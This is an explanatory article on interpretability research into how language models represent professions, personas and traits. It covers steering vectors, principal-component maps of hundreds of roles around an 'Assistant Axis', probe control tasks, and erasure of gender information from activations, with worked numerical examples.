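# Professions and personas in language-model activations: what can be read, steered and combined

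## What it means for a model to represent a profession or persona

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next, and it produces a long answer by repeating that step. Developers who build products on such a model usually begin by giving it a role in the system prompt, an instruction that users rarely see (for example, "You are an experienced nurse"). Neumann and colleagues (2026) found instructions about role or identity in over 90% of the 1,309 system prompts they analysed. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, a study of occupations by Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), cites this figure.

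It is hard to tell from a model's answers alone what such an instruction changes inside the model. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues give the example of a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer and a professor of corporations law. The two can answer many questions alike, so a reader may never learn whether the model treats them as different roles. Researchers therefore examine the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. In this literature, a persona is any character a model may take on, professions included, and a trait is a quality of character such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

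### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one in a table called the embedding matrix. Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers, of which the open model Qwen3-32B has 64. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multi-layer perceptron processes each token's vector separately (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*).

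Each step adds its result to the vector, which is therefore a running total from the first layer to the last, called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the total at the last token into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer. In GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, each activation consists of 1,600 numbers. A question of 20 tokens yields 1,280 activations in a 64-layer model, and researchers who report finding "the nurse direction" have chosen among them or averaged over some of them.

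A vector of 1,600 numbers is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers. In Beckmann and Butlin's account, features such as "plays basketball" correspond to directions rather than single numbers. The further an activation extends along a direction, the more salient that feature is for that token at that stage. This is a working hypothesis, and most of the methods below rely on it.

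### Four senses of "representing a nurse"

The claim that a model represents nurses could mean that it represents the word "nurse", a person in a text as a nurse, the user as a nurse, or itself in the role of a nurse. Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the others.

The embedding matrix holds one starting vector for the word "nurse", whether the sentence is about a hospital or nurse sharks. Only the later layers distinguish the two uses. The starting vector reflects which words appear near "nurse" in the training text, but it doesn't show whom the model is describing or imitating.

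A text may also describe somebody who is a nurse, and the model then has to attach that property to the right person. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied this in *Slot Machines*, using character traits instead of jobs. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight people, gave every person one of 15 traits, and read Qwen3-32B's activations at the ends of sentences. From the tokens about one person, they could recover both that person's trait and the previous person's, but along different directions. The weights for "the current person is brave" and "the previous person is brave" hardly correlated (r = 0.11), so even within this single sense of representing a trait, there was no one direction for it. To answer questions such as whether anyone in the story was tall, the model used only the current-person representation, although the answer could also be recovered from the previous-person one.

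A model may also represent its user's profession or persona, even if the user never states it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) recovered users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, but not occupation, from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. One kind of classifier reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. These accuracies don't establish that the model represents its user, though it may, because the wording of the conversations is enough to predict the same attributes with similar accuracy. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier that used only counts of short word and letter sequences, with no language model, reached 0.98 for age, 0.92 for gender, 0.97 for education and 0.96 for socioeconomic status on the same conversations.

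Lastly, the model itself may answer as a nurse because a system prompt instructs it to. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues study occupations in this sense, which matters most for products. The model appears to represent a nurse it plays at least partly differently from a nurse in a story it writes, although it produces a nurse's words in both cases. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a large number of more interpretable features, and reports that personas the model plays keep a core of features belonging to its default character, the helpful Assistant. Characters in stories the model writes lack this core.

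The senses can also overlap. When Bogdan and Lindsey had the user and the assistant describe themselves, the activations encoded those self-descriptions in the same way as descriptions of invented characters. This result concerns traits stated in the text, so it does not show that the model treats the user as just another character when, for example, the user's job is evident only from their vocabulary. Similarly, an assistant that describes itself as patient is not necessarily playing a patient persona. Findings about one sense therefore need to be checked case by case before they are applied to another.

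### Finding a direction and pushing along it

The commonest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Collect activations h(x) from examples with the property (n₊ of them) and from examples without it (n₋ of them), and compute the difference in means:

v = (1/n₊) Σ h(x₊) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x₋)

The role vector for "nurse" is the direction from a model's default activations to its activations when it answers as a nurse. In a simplified model whose activations have only two numbers, two answers given as a nurse might yield (4, 6) and (6, 4), with mean (5, 5). Two answers given in the default character might yield (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). Subtracting the default mean from the nurse mean gives the role vector, v = (3, 4).

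Subtraction removes what the two groups share and keeps every difference between them, including unintended ones. If the nurse answers were all about wounds and the default answers about recipes, v would point partly from recipes to wounds. To guard against this, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues had every role answer the same questions, drawn from all the roles' fields, and subtracted the model's default activation on each question from the role's activation on that question.

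Two directions can then be compared by the angle between them, through cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The nurse vector (3, 4) has length 5. If a doctor vector were (4, 3), the cosine would be (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, so the two vectors would point in nearly the same direction. A vector (4, −3) would be at a right angle to the nurse vector, with a cosine of 0. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, unlike in two dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 between two role vectors would be a sizeable overlap.

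A probe is a simple classifier, or just a projection, that reads a property from activations. We can build a crude one from v. Dividing v by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), and the probe scores a new activation by multiplying it by this vector entry by entry and adding up the results. The nurse mean scores 7 and the default mean scores 2, so 4.5 is a natural cut-off. A new activation of (4, 3) scores 4.8, so the probe classifies it as a nurse. Linear probes usually learn their weights from labelled examples instead, but they use them in the same way. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, as the unused half of Bogdan and Lindsey's finding shows.

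Steering tests for use. While the model writes, the experimenter replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αv

and watches what happens to the text. Starting from the default mean (2, 1), a strength of α = 1 lands exactly on the nurse mean (5, 5). A strength of 0.5 stops at the cut-off, (3.5, 3). A strength of 2 arrives at (8, 9), which is further out than any activation in the examples, and nothing guarantees that the model still writes sensible text there.

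The formula leaves three choices to the experimenter, and the first is the layer. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, added a vector for the topic of weddings to GPT-2-XL at one layer after another. The vector worked even at the first layer, worked best around layer 6 and became less effective after that. At the best layer, more than 90% of the continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector. The best layer varies with the model. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, found that trait vectors most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. A null result at one badly chosen layer is therefore weak evidence that a vector doesn't work.

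The choice of token positions determines which part of the text is steered. Turner and colleagues added their vector at a subset of positions. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues steered only the text the model generated, so the model processed the prompt without steering.

The strength α controls how far the activation moves. The distance is α times the length of v, which differs between traits, layers and models, so values of α from different papers can't be compared directly. For example, Zeng and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2.5, while Turner and colleagues mention that theirs typically stay below 15. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues make strengths comparable by rescaling each vector to a fixed fraction of the typical activation size at its layer.

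### From word vectors to trait vectors

This geometry predates today's chat models. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings, which were fixed vectors of 300 numbers learned from Google News. They projected occupation words onto the difference between "she" and "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist fell toward "she", and maestro, skipper and protege toward "he". These positions correlated moderately with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is (Spearman's ρ = 0.51). A single word pair gives a noisy estimate of the gender direction, because differences such as "woman" minus "man" and "grandmother" minus "grandfather" are not parallel in practice. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore extracted the main direction shared by ten such pairs.

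Turner and colleagues applied the same subtraction to a model's activations and called the method activation addition. They ran the model once on "Love" and once on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, scaled the difference and added it while the model continued a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". One pair of prompts was enough, without the optimisation that earlier steering vectors had needed. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, then automated the choice of prompts and averaged over many answers. According to Beckmann and Butlin, they extracted vectors in two open models for seven traits, none of which is a profession (evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour).

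Later studies reuse this procedure so often that its steps are worth having in full. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) follow it in *Neural Transparency*, with these particulars:

1. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts for the trait. For empathy, one prompt of a pair asks for deep understanding and compassion, and its counterpart asks for detachment and facts only.
2. The same model writes 40 questions on which the trait could show, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job.
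3. The target model, here Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answers every question under all ten prompts. That makes 400 answers, and the experimenters store the activations from each.
4. A judge, which is another language model, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Answers to the encouraging prompts stay in if they score above 50, answers to the discouraging prompts if they score below 50.
5. The experimenters average the activations over the tokens of each answer, and then over all the answers kept on each side.
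6. They subtract the discouraged mean from the encouraged mean, which yields one trait vector per layer.

Many papers call the result a persona vector, though it represents a trait rather than a whole character. The details vary by study. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions and also requires a coherence score of at least 50. It computes three versions of each vector, using the mean over the prompt, the mean over the answer, and the last token of the prompt, and uses the answer version in its experiments. *PERSONA* (2026) also has a language model write the scoring rubrics, and reports that using larger models to write the prompts improves results slightly. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which also maps 275 roles, applies the prompt-writing procedure to 240 traits, with 2,400 answers on each side of every trait.

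The judge's filter removes answers in which the prompt failed to produce the trait. This is sensible, but it means that the sycophancy vector reflects what the judge counts as sycophancy. The procedure also measures each trait from its opposite, whereas a role vector is measured from the model's default character. The empathy vector runs from detachment to empathy, and an ordinary assistant answer may lie anywhere between the two, perhaps already close to empathy. A nurse vector and an empathy vector of equal length therefore do not represent equal departures from the model's normal behaviour.

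### Three claims that need separate evidence

Reports of a "nurse vector" or a "persona space" can involve three different claims, which are easy to confuse.

The weakest claim is descriptive: a structure in the activations summarises or predicts how personas differ. Failure of vectors from one set of questions to distinguish the same roles on a new set would count against this claim. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ran a test of this kind on six occupational roles in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Vectors from questions inside a role's field agreed better with the same role's vectors from questions outside that field than with other roles' vectors. Repeated extractions were also stable, with every vector closest to the average for its own role.

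A persona is steerable if adding its vector makes the model express it more than adding a random vector of equal size does. The random vector is a necessary control because adding any large vector may change the model's style, and a judge may mistake that change for the role. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues include this control, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they do not. Zeng and colleagues use a looser standard, calling a trait steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and gained at least 10 points with it.

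A direction can reliably identify a role in a model's activations yet have little effect when used to steer the model. The Llama and Qwen vectors passed the same activation tests, but when added during generation without a role prompt, the Qwen vectors raised the share of coherent, fully in-role answers by up to 22.8 percentage points, and the Llama vectors by at most 7.0. Successful steering can also be weak evidence of how the model represents the role without steering, because an added vector may act through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

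The most ambitious claim is that personas are compositional, meaning that a fixed rule, usually addition, predicts a combination from its parts. Formal tests of additivity make this claim precise. If adding a nurse vector and a scepticism vector left the model neither nurse-like nor sceptical, while a prompt for a sceptical nurse worked, addition would be the wrong rule for that pair. Zeng and colleagues observed similar failures among traits. They steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits and compared each trait's score with its score when steered alone. In 40 pairs, both scores fell by more than 20 points out of 100, even though each trait in those pairs had responded to steering alone. Success with single vectors therefore doesn't reliably predict that their sum will work. However, some of the failures may only be overshoot, because the study added both vectors at the highest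 strength tested, which can move an activation well beyond the range that either vector reaches alone.

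## What a map of hundreds of roles shows

If personas consist of a few shared parts, a large collection of them should vary in only a few ways. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found that between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, cover most of the variation among 275 roles. Inferring shared parts from a small number of dimensions is much less safe than the reverse.

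### How 275 roles became points in a space

Lu and colleagues compiled their list of roles with the help of the language model Claude Sonnet 4. The list includes jobs such as lawyer and engineer, as well as the jester, the ghost and the hive. Claude also wrote five system prompts per role, guided by examples such as a request for a programmer who loves to spend time debugging. Three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, then played each role and answered the same 240 questions, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under all five prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. To record each model's default character, the researchers also asked it the same questions without a system prompt and under four prompts that told it to behave normally.

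Another language model judged how fully each answer was in role. An answer counted as fully in role if the model assumed the character and never mentioned being an AI, and as somewhat in role if the model called itself an AI but showed some of the character's attributes. The experimenters discarded the rest. When a role had at least ten answers in either category, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of those answers. One role can therefore supply two averages, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". This produced 448 averages for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama, so Beckmann and Butlin simplify when they describe a cloud of 275 points.

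Lu and colleagues call these averages role vectors. A role vector as defined earlier starts from the default character instead, and simple arithmetic links the two. Write rᵢ for the average of role i, r̄ for the mean of all the averages and d for the default average. Then

rᵢ − d = (rᵢ − r̄) + (r̄ − d)

The term r̄ − d is the average change from playing a role, so it is the same for every role. The map shows only the term rᵢ − r̄, which distinguishes one role from another.

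### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes a cloud of points by the directions in which it is widest. The first component is the direction u, of length 1, that maximises

Σᵢ (u · (rᵢ − r̄))²

Each later component is the direction that maximises the same sum while staying at right angles to all earlier components. Dividing a component's sum by the total over all components gives the share of the variance it explains.

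Suppose each activation had only two numbers and the map held four roles, with a mean of (12, 12). The first component is (0.8, 0.6) and the second is (−0.6, 0.8).

| Role | Average | After subtracting the mean | Position on first component | Position on second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | (17, 22) | (5, 10) | 10 | 5 |
| Accountant | (23, 14) | (11, 2) | 10 | −5 |
| Ghost | (1, 10) | (−11, −2) | −10 | 5 |
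| Bard | (7, 2) | (−5, −10) | −10 | −5 |

The squared positions add up to 400 on the first component and 100 on the second, so the first explains 80% of the variance. Keeping only the first component would summarize this cloud well by the usual standard, but it would lose every difference between the lawyer and the accountant.

In the real data, each cloud has several hundred components, but just 4 explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These components describe differences between averages, however, and averaging over hundreds of answers has already removed most of the variation between individual answers. In 18,777 ordinary assistant answers, Lu and colleagues found that the components of persona space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in the activations. They suggest that the rest reflects the content and syntax of the answers.

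### Where professions and the Assistant lie

The first component means much the same thing in all three models. The roles' loadings on it correlate at more than 0.92 between any two models.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components for 70% of variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| One end of the first component | engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner, forecaster | evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant | interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant |
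| The other end | bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic | bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor | ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard |

Many office and advisory professions fall towards the engineer-and-consultant end. Lawyers, accountants, economists, nutritionists and secretaries are among the 50 roles closest to the models' default character. Performers and artists lie further from that default. The actor is one of Qwen's five most extreme roles in the other direction, and the poet and the comedian are among the roles least similar to Qwen's default. Professions therefore appear near both ends of the map's main direction rather than in a single region.

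Later components separate some jobs from others, but less consistently. The second component runs from the chef and the bartender to the theorist in Gemma, but from the swarm and the hive to the teenager and the amateur in Qwen and Llama. Qwen's third component has caregivers and counsellors at one end and hackers and spies at the other. Lu and colleagues named the components based on the roles at their ends, and put question marks after their labels for the third.

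The default character sits near one end of the first component, 0.03 from the end if the full range of the roles' positions is 1. On the other leading components it is well inside the range, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis as the default average minus the mean of the fully in-role averages, which is d − r̄ in the notation above, with r̄ restricted to fully in-role answers. At the middle layer, the axis's cosine similarity with the first component exceeds 0.71 in every model. The method does not guarantee this agreement, because the first component is computed from differences among roles, without the default average.

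The filter may still have helped, because the "somewhat" averages come from answers in which the model calls itself an AI, and including them adds a contrast between AI and character to the cloud. A second map, of 240 traits, has no such split but looks similar. Its first component runs from calm, methodical and conscientious to flippant, mercurial and bitter, and 4 to 7 components explain 70% of the variance. Llama 3.1 70B is an exception among the role maps because its default character did not lie at one end of the first component. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend computing the axis directly as a difference in means in any new model.

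### The axis before post-training

Developers make an assistant by first training a base model on large amounts of text, then training it further to answer as a helpful character, a stage called post-training. Lu and colleagues asked which stage the axis comes from. They ran the post-trained version's answers through the base version of Gemma 2 27B and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those from the post-trained version. The result shows that the base model already distinguishes the texts of different characters along similar directions, although it was processing finished role-play and had not adopted a role itself.

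Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer base Gemma and base Llama 3.1 70B as they completed openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the models more often described supportive and professional work, such as that of therapists and consultants, and less often gave a religious or spiritual purpose. When completing openings for self-descriptions, they mentioned more agreeable traits. Lu and colleagues infer that the Assistant inherits much from helpful human characters in the pre-training text and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, later.

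The mix of jobs depended on the steering vector. In Gemma, the first component produced more professional occupations and fewer in mental health than the Assistant Axis did, although the two vectors are similar.

### What steering along the axis changed

Lu and colleagues tested the post-trained models on the 50 roles nearest the Assistant, pairing new system prompts for these roles with questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, the models typically took on the job but still presented themselves as AIs. Qwen, prompted to be a debugger, gave its name as Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Under steering, Qwen tended to invent human identities, Gemma tended to produce nonhuman ones, and Llama produced both about equally.

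Stronger steering made the models write in a more mystical, theatrical way in almost any job. Gemma's output as a statistician included the phrase "the sweet nectar of a bell curve's perfect symmetry". Anthropic, the AI company where several of the authors work, suggests in its summary that this style may be a shared behaviour at the extreme of "average role-playing". It also reports that steering towards the Assistant made the models more resistant to role-play prompts.

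Steering along the axis therefore changes how completely a model enters a role, but the system prompt set the role throughout. The experiments compared these steered answers with unsteered answers and with answers steered along the similar first component. They did not include a random vector of equal size, so they do not meet the standard set earlier for "steerable". Steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, which makes a merely generic disturbance unlikely, though such a disturbance could partly explain the mystical prose at high strengths. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they interpreted the other components mainly by inspection and that steering experiments would be needed to understand them properly.

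### Why few dimensions need not mean few parts

PCA finds the directions along which a sample varies most, so its components depend on which roles are included. If we remove the ghost and the bard from the small example, what used to be the second component accounts for all the remaining variance, up from 20%, even though the lawyer and the accountant have not moved. Similarly, the leading components of a map of professions alone could explain little of the variance in a map that includes leviathans and wraiths.

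Lu and colleagues grant that their list of roles is probably incomplete, but take the low number of dimensions as a sign that they captured important ones. The low number is not enough to show this, because it includes only directions in which the sampled roles differ and leaves out any along which they happen to be alike.

The comparison between models is also imperfect, because the filter left a different set of averages in each. Llama's 19 components summarise 377 averages, while Qwen's 8 summarise 463.

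Large variance also doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on behaviour. The averages cover every token of the answers, so changing the style of every sentence shifts them far more than changing one decision in a long answer. Two closely related professions could differ in whether a clinician may prescribe a drug, which would barely shift the average. In Llama, the first 19 components account for 70% of the variance, and differences of this kind may lie in the more than 350 components that make up the other 30%. Only direct tests, such as those on six occupational role vectors, can show whether these differences are large enough to steer with.

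*K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) reports a related gap between how closely a model's activations match a persona and how strongly its text expresses that persona. The evidence is narrow. The paper tests one pair of characters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a deadpan emergency nurse and an anxious newcomer to programming, chosen because they lie unusually far apart. Each intervention produced ten short answers to one question about a dead sourdough starter.

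Whether roles and traits combine by addition is a separate question from how many dimensions the map has. PCA writes every average as the overall mean plus a weighted sum of components, but it can do this for any cloud of points, including a random one. The compositional claim is that adding the positions of the nurse and the sceptic, measured from the default, gives the position of a sceptical nurse. If the nurse is at (3, 0) and the sceptic at (0, 3), the sceptical nurse should be at (3, 3). If that character is actually at (1, −2), the prediction is wrong even though the map still has two dimensions. A hundred independent traits could also add perfectly and need a hundred dimensions.

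The cloud may also be curved, in which case adding two points on it can give a point off it. On a circle of radius 5, for example, the points (5, 0) and (0, 5) add up to (5, 5), which lies outside the circle. *PersonaManifold* (2026) treats personas as points on a curved surface. It uses about 2,000 personas, including professions and 500 literary characters, and steers along paths that follow the estimated surface instead of straight lines. Lu and colleagues think their assumption of a linear Assistant direction is probably flawed.

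### Which layers separate personas

Lu and colleagues drew their maps at the middle layer, and other layers can give a different impression. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of three 32-layer models. It measured how well the activations at each statement's last token separated statements that fit a persona from statements that did not. The 14 personas covered personality traits, ethical theories and political positions, but no occupations.

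The separation was large only in the final third of the layers. The silhouette score is near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly distinct ones. For agreeableness in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it rose from 0.50 in an early layer to 0.79 in the last. Even there, the personas shared part of the activation. Of its 4,096 numbers, 17.6% helped mark all five ethical theories, and 9.4% helped mark all four political positions.

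Cintas and colleagues did not alter any activations, and studies that altered them point to earlier layers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that trait vectors change direction sharply after one attention step, at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering individual attention and perceptron steps had substantial effects almost only there. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) replaced activations in one run of a model with those from another. They conclude that early perceptron layers enrich the tokens that name a persona, and that middle attention layers use the result to shape the answer.

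These findings are compatible, because a persona can be easiest to read in a late layer, where few layers remain for a change to take effect. The studies also measured different things, since the models in Cintas and colleagues' study read statements and did not play a role. Intervention can also work best after the middle layers. When Lu and colleagues limited how far activations could move from the Assistant, their best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

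### From a map to distinct characters

Beckmann and Butlin draw on this work in a philosophical argument about which things associated with a language model, if any, could count as minds. They propose that a persona might mark the boundary of a mind. A low-dimensional space alone doesn't support this proposal, because if the space were a smooth continuum, any boundary around a character would be arbitrary. They therefore suggest that the space contains basins of attraction, which are regions where a model tends to settle and stay.

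Their examples are the Assistant, an "evil" persona that appears after certain kinds of narrow training, and "Aura", a character that claims to be conscious. Lu and colleagues had simulated a conversation that gradually drew Qwen into such claims, and Qwen's activations moved steadily away from the Assistant. When they kept the activations from falling below a threshold on the axis, the claims disappeared. This is good evidence that position on the axis matters, but it does not establish a boundary between two regions, because gradual movement through a continuum would look the same.

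Another result from Lu and colleagues fits poorly with the idea of basins. Across 15,000 user messages, the content of the latest message predicted where the model's next answer would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), and they conclude that this content mattered more than the model's earlier position. If the model were in a basin, its earlier position should matter. The objection is weaker because the latest message itself depends on the conversation so far.

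Beckmann and Butlin also have evidence on the other side. They took an Aura conversation with Qwen and edited the stored attention data for the model's own earlier answers, shifting it towards the Assistant by about 15% and leaving the text unchanged. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a "language model" every time. A persona can therefore persist through stored activations as well as through the text, but this doesn't require basins. To test for basins, one could start a model from many positions between the Assistant and Aura, continue each conversation with the same neutral messages, and see whether the positions gather at a few points or stay spread out.

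## Probes for occupation, gender and competence

A map of roles compares whole characters, while a probe reads one chosen property, such as a user's gender or the model's estimate of their competence. Researchers call a property decodable if a probe can read it. A model does not necessarily use a decodable property, so a claim that it is secretly biased needs evidence that it uses the property, as well as a successful probe.

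### What a probe can learn by itself

A trained probe may succeed because it is good at learning, and not because the activations are organised by the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in an early language model called ELMo. They first trained probes to read each word's part of speech from its activation. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the probes again. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising which word has which. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

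selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the part-of-speech task and 71.2% on a control task with meaningless labels, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the network did almost as well on meaningless labels, its success is weak evidence about how ELMo organises parts of speech. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

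Similarly, if a study of occupations uses 20 job titles, a flexible probe could sort them into prestigious and ordinary jobs by memorising each title's label. It would do just as well if the researcher had assigned the labels at random.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but argues that control tasks are unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. Control tasks are also less suited to difference-in-means directions, because researchers often compute these directions on one set of examples and score them on another. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) therefore uses two controls, one with randomised labels and one with random directions, and compares its results with the spread of each control's scores.

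### Removing a property to test whether the model uses it

Selectivity describes what a probe can read, not whether the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested use by erasing properties from the activations of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. If BERT relies on a property, erasing it should worsen the predictions more than deleting the same number of random directions.

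Their erasure method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Take the direction w, of length 1, along which the classifier reads the property, and delete the part of each activation that lies along it: h′ = h − (h · w)w.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left. It cannot use the deleted direction, but it may find another.
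4. Repeat until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest value.

For a property with many values, such as part of speech, each round removes several directions. The table gives results for four of the six properties, in percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest value | Word prediction before | After erasing the property | After deleting random directions |
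|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but erasing this information did not harm word prediction. Across all six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from erasure (Spearman's ρ of about 0.09).

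BERT may still use phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues erased them just before the final prediction, and suggest that the model may have processed them earlier. When they repeated the test on words hidden from the model, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. A finding that a model does not use a property therefore applies only to the layer and task tested.

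A drop in performance isn't conclusive either, because erasure can remove more than its target. To erase grammatical dependencies, INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting as many random dimensions lowered performance almost as much. As a check, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the true labels back and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered to only 73.8%, so they concluded that INLP had also removed unrelated features. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two other erasure methods that are expected to remove the target more precisely.

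### Why erasing gender also costs information about profession

Changing one property without affecting another is hard when the two are correlated, as gender and profession are. Much of the work on separating these two uses the dataset from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which contains 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. The paper trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from their biography, leaving out the opening sentence because it states the occupation. The classifiers used word counts, word embeddings or a small neural network, not the activations of a large language model. The word-count classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. As a result, women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it recognised.

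De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr". The classifiers predicted occupations about as well as before, and the gaps between men and women shrank but remained. A classifier could predict gender from the edited text with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, even when each occupation had equal numbers of men and women. Clues included the words "husband" and "mother", and so many words correlated with gender that deleting them all was not feasible.

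Later researchers erased gender from the vectors instead of the text. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced INLP and applied it to BERT's activations for these biographies. The typical gap between recognition rates for men and women fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy on professions fell by 5.51%.

An invented example shows how such a drawback arises. Suppose a model represents each of ten people with two activations. The first is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and the second is 1 for men and −1 for women. Most of the surgeons are men and most of the nurses are women.

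| | Number of people | Activation | After one round of INLP | After two rounds | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 4 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| Female surgeon | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.6, 0) |
| Male nurse | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Female nurse | 4 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.4, 0) |

In the first round, INLP deletes the second number, leaving only profession. A classifier can still guess gender correctly for eight people out of ten by labeling every surgeon a man and every nurse a woman. This is better than chance, so INLP continues and deletes profession too. An experimenter can stop after the first round to keep profession, but it will still give an indirect clue to gender.

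The same limit applies to the real biographies, where occupation alone predicts gender with at least 62% accuracy, according to *TaCo* (2023). An erasure method that pushes gender prediction below that level must also make some occupations unpredictable.

*LEACE* (2023) presents a gentler method, which makes the smallest change that removes all correlation between the activations and the property. When the experimenter knows everyone's gender, the method subtracts the average activation for each person's gender and adds back the overall average. In the example, the average is (0.6, 1) for men, (−0.6, −1) for women and (0, 0) overall, so a male surgeon moves from (1, 1) to (0.4, 0). The ordinary version of LEACE, which does not require each person's gender when it is applied, gives the same result here.

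After LEACE, men and women have the same average, and surgeons are still distinguishable from nurses. But male surgeons and female nurses, the two most common groups, now differ by only 0.8 in the first number instead of 2. In real activations, which are noisier, a classifier would confuse them more often.

The four groups also still have different values, so a nonlinear classifier could recover gender perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes this as a general limit of linear erasure. Among surgeons alone, even a cut-off at 1 separates the women from the men. The paper therefore distinguishes removing gender across the whole dataset from removing it within each value of the task, which here would mean within each profession.

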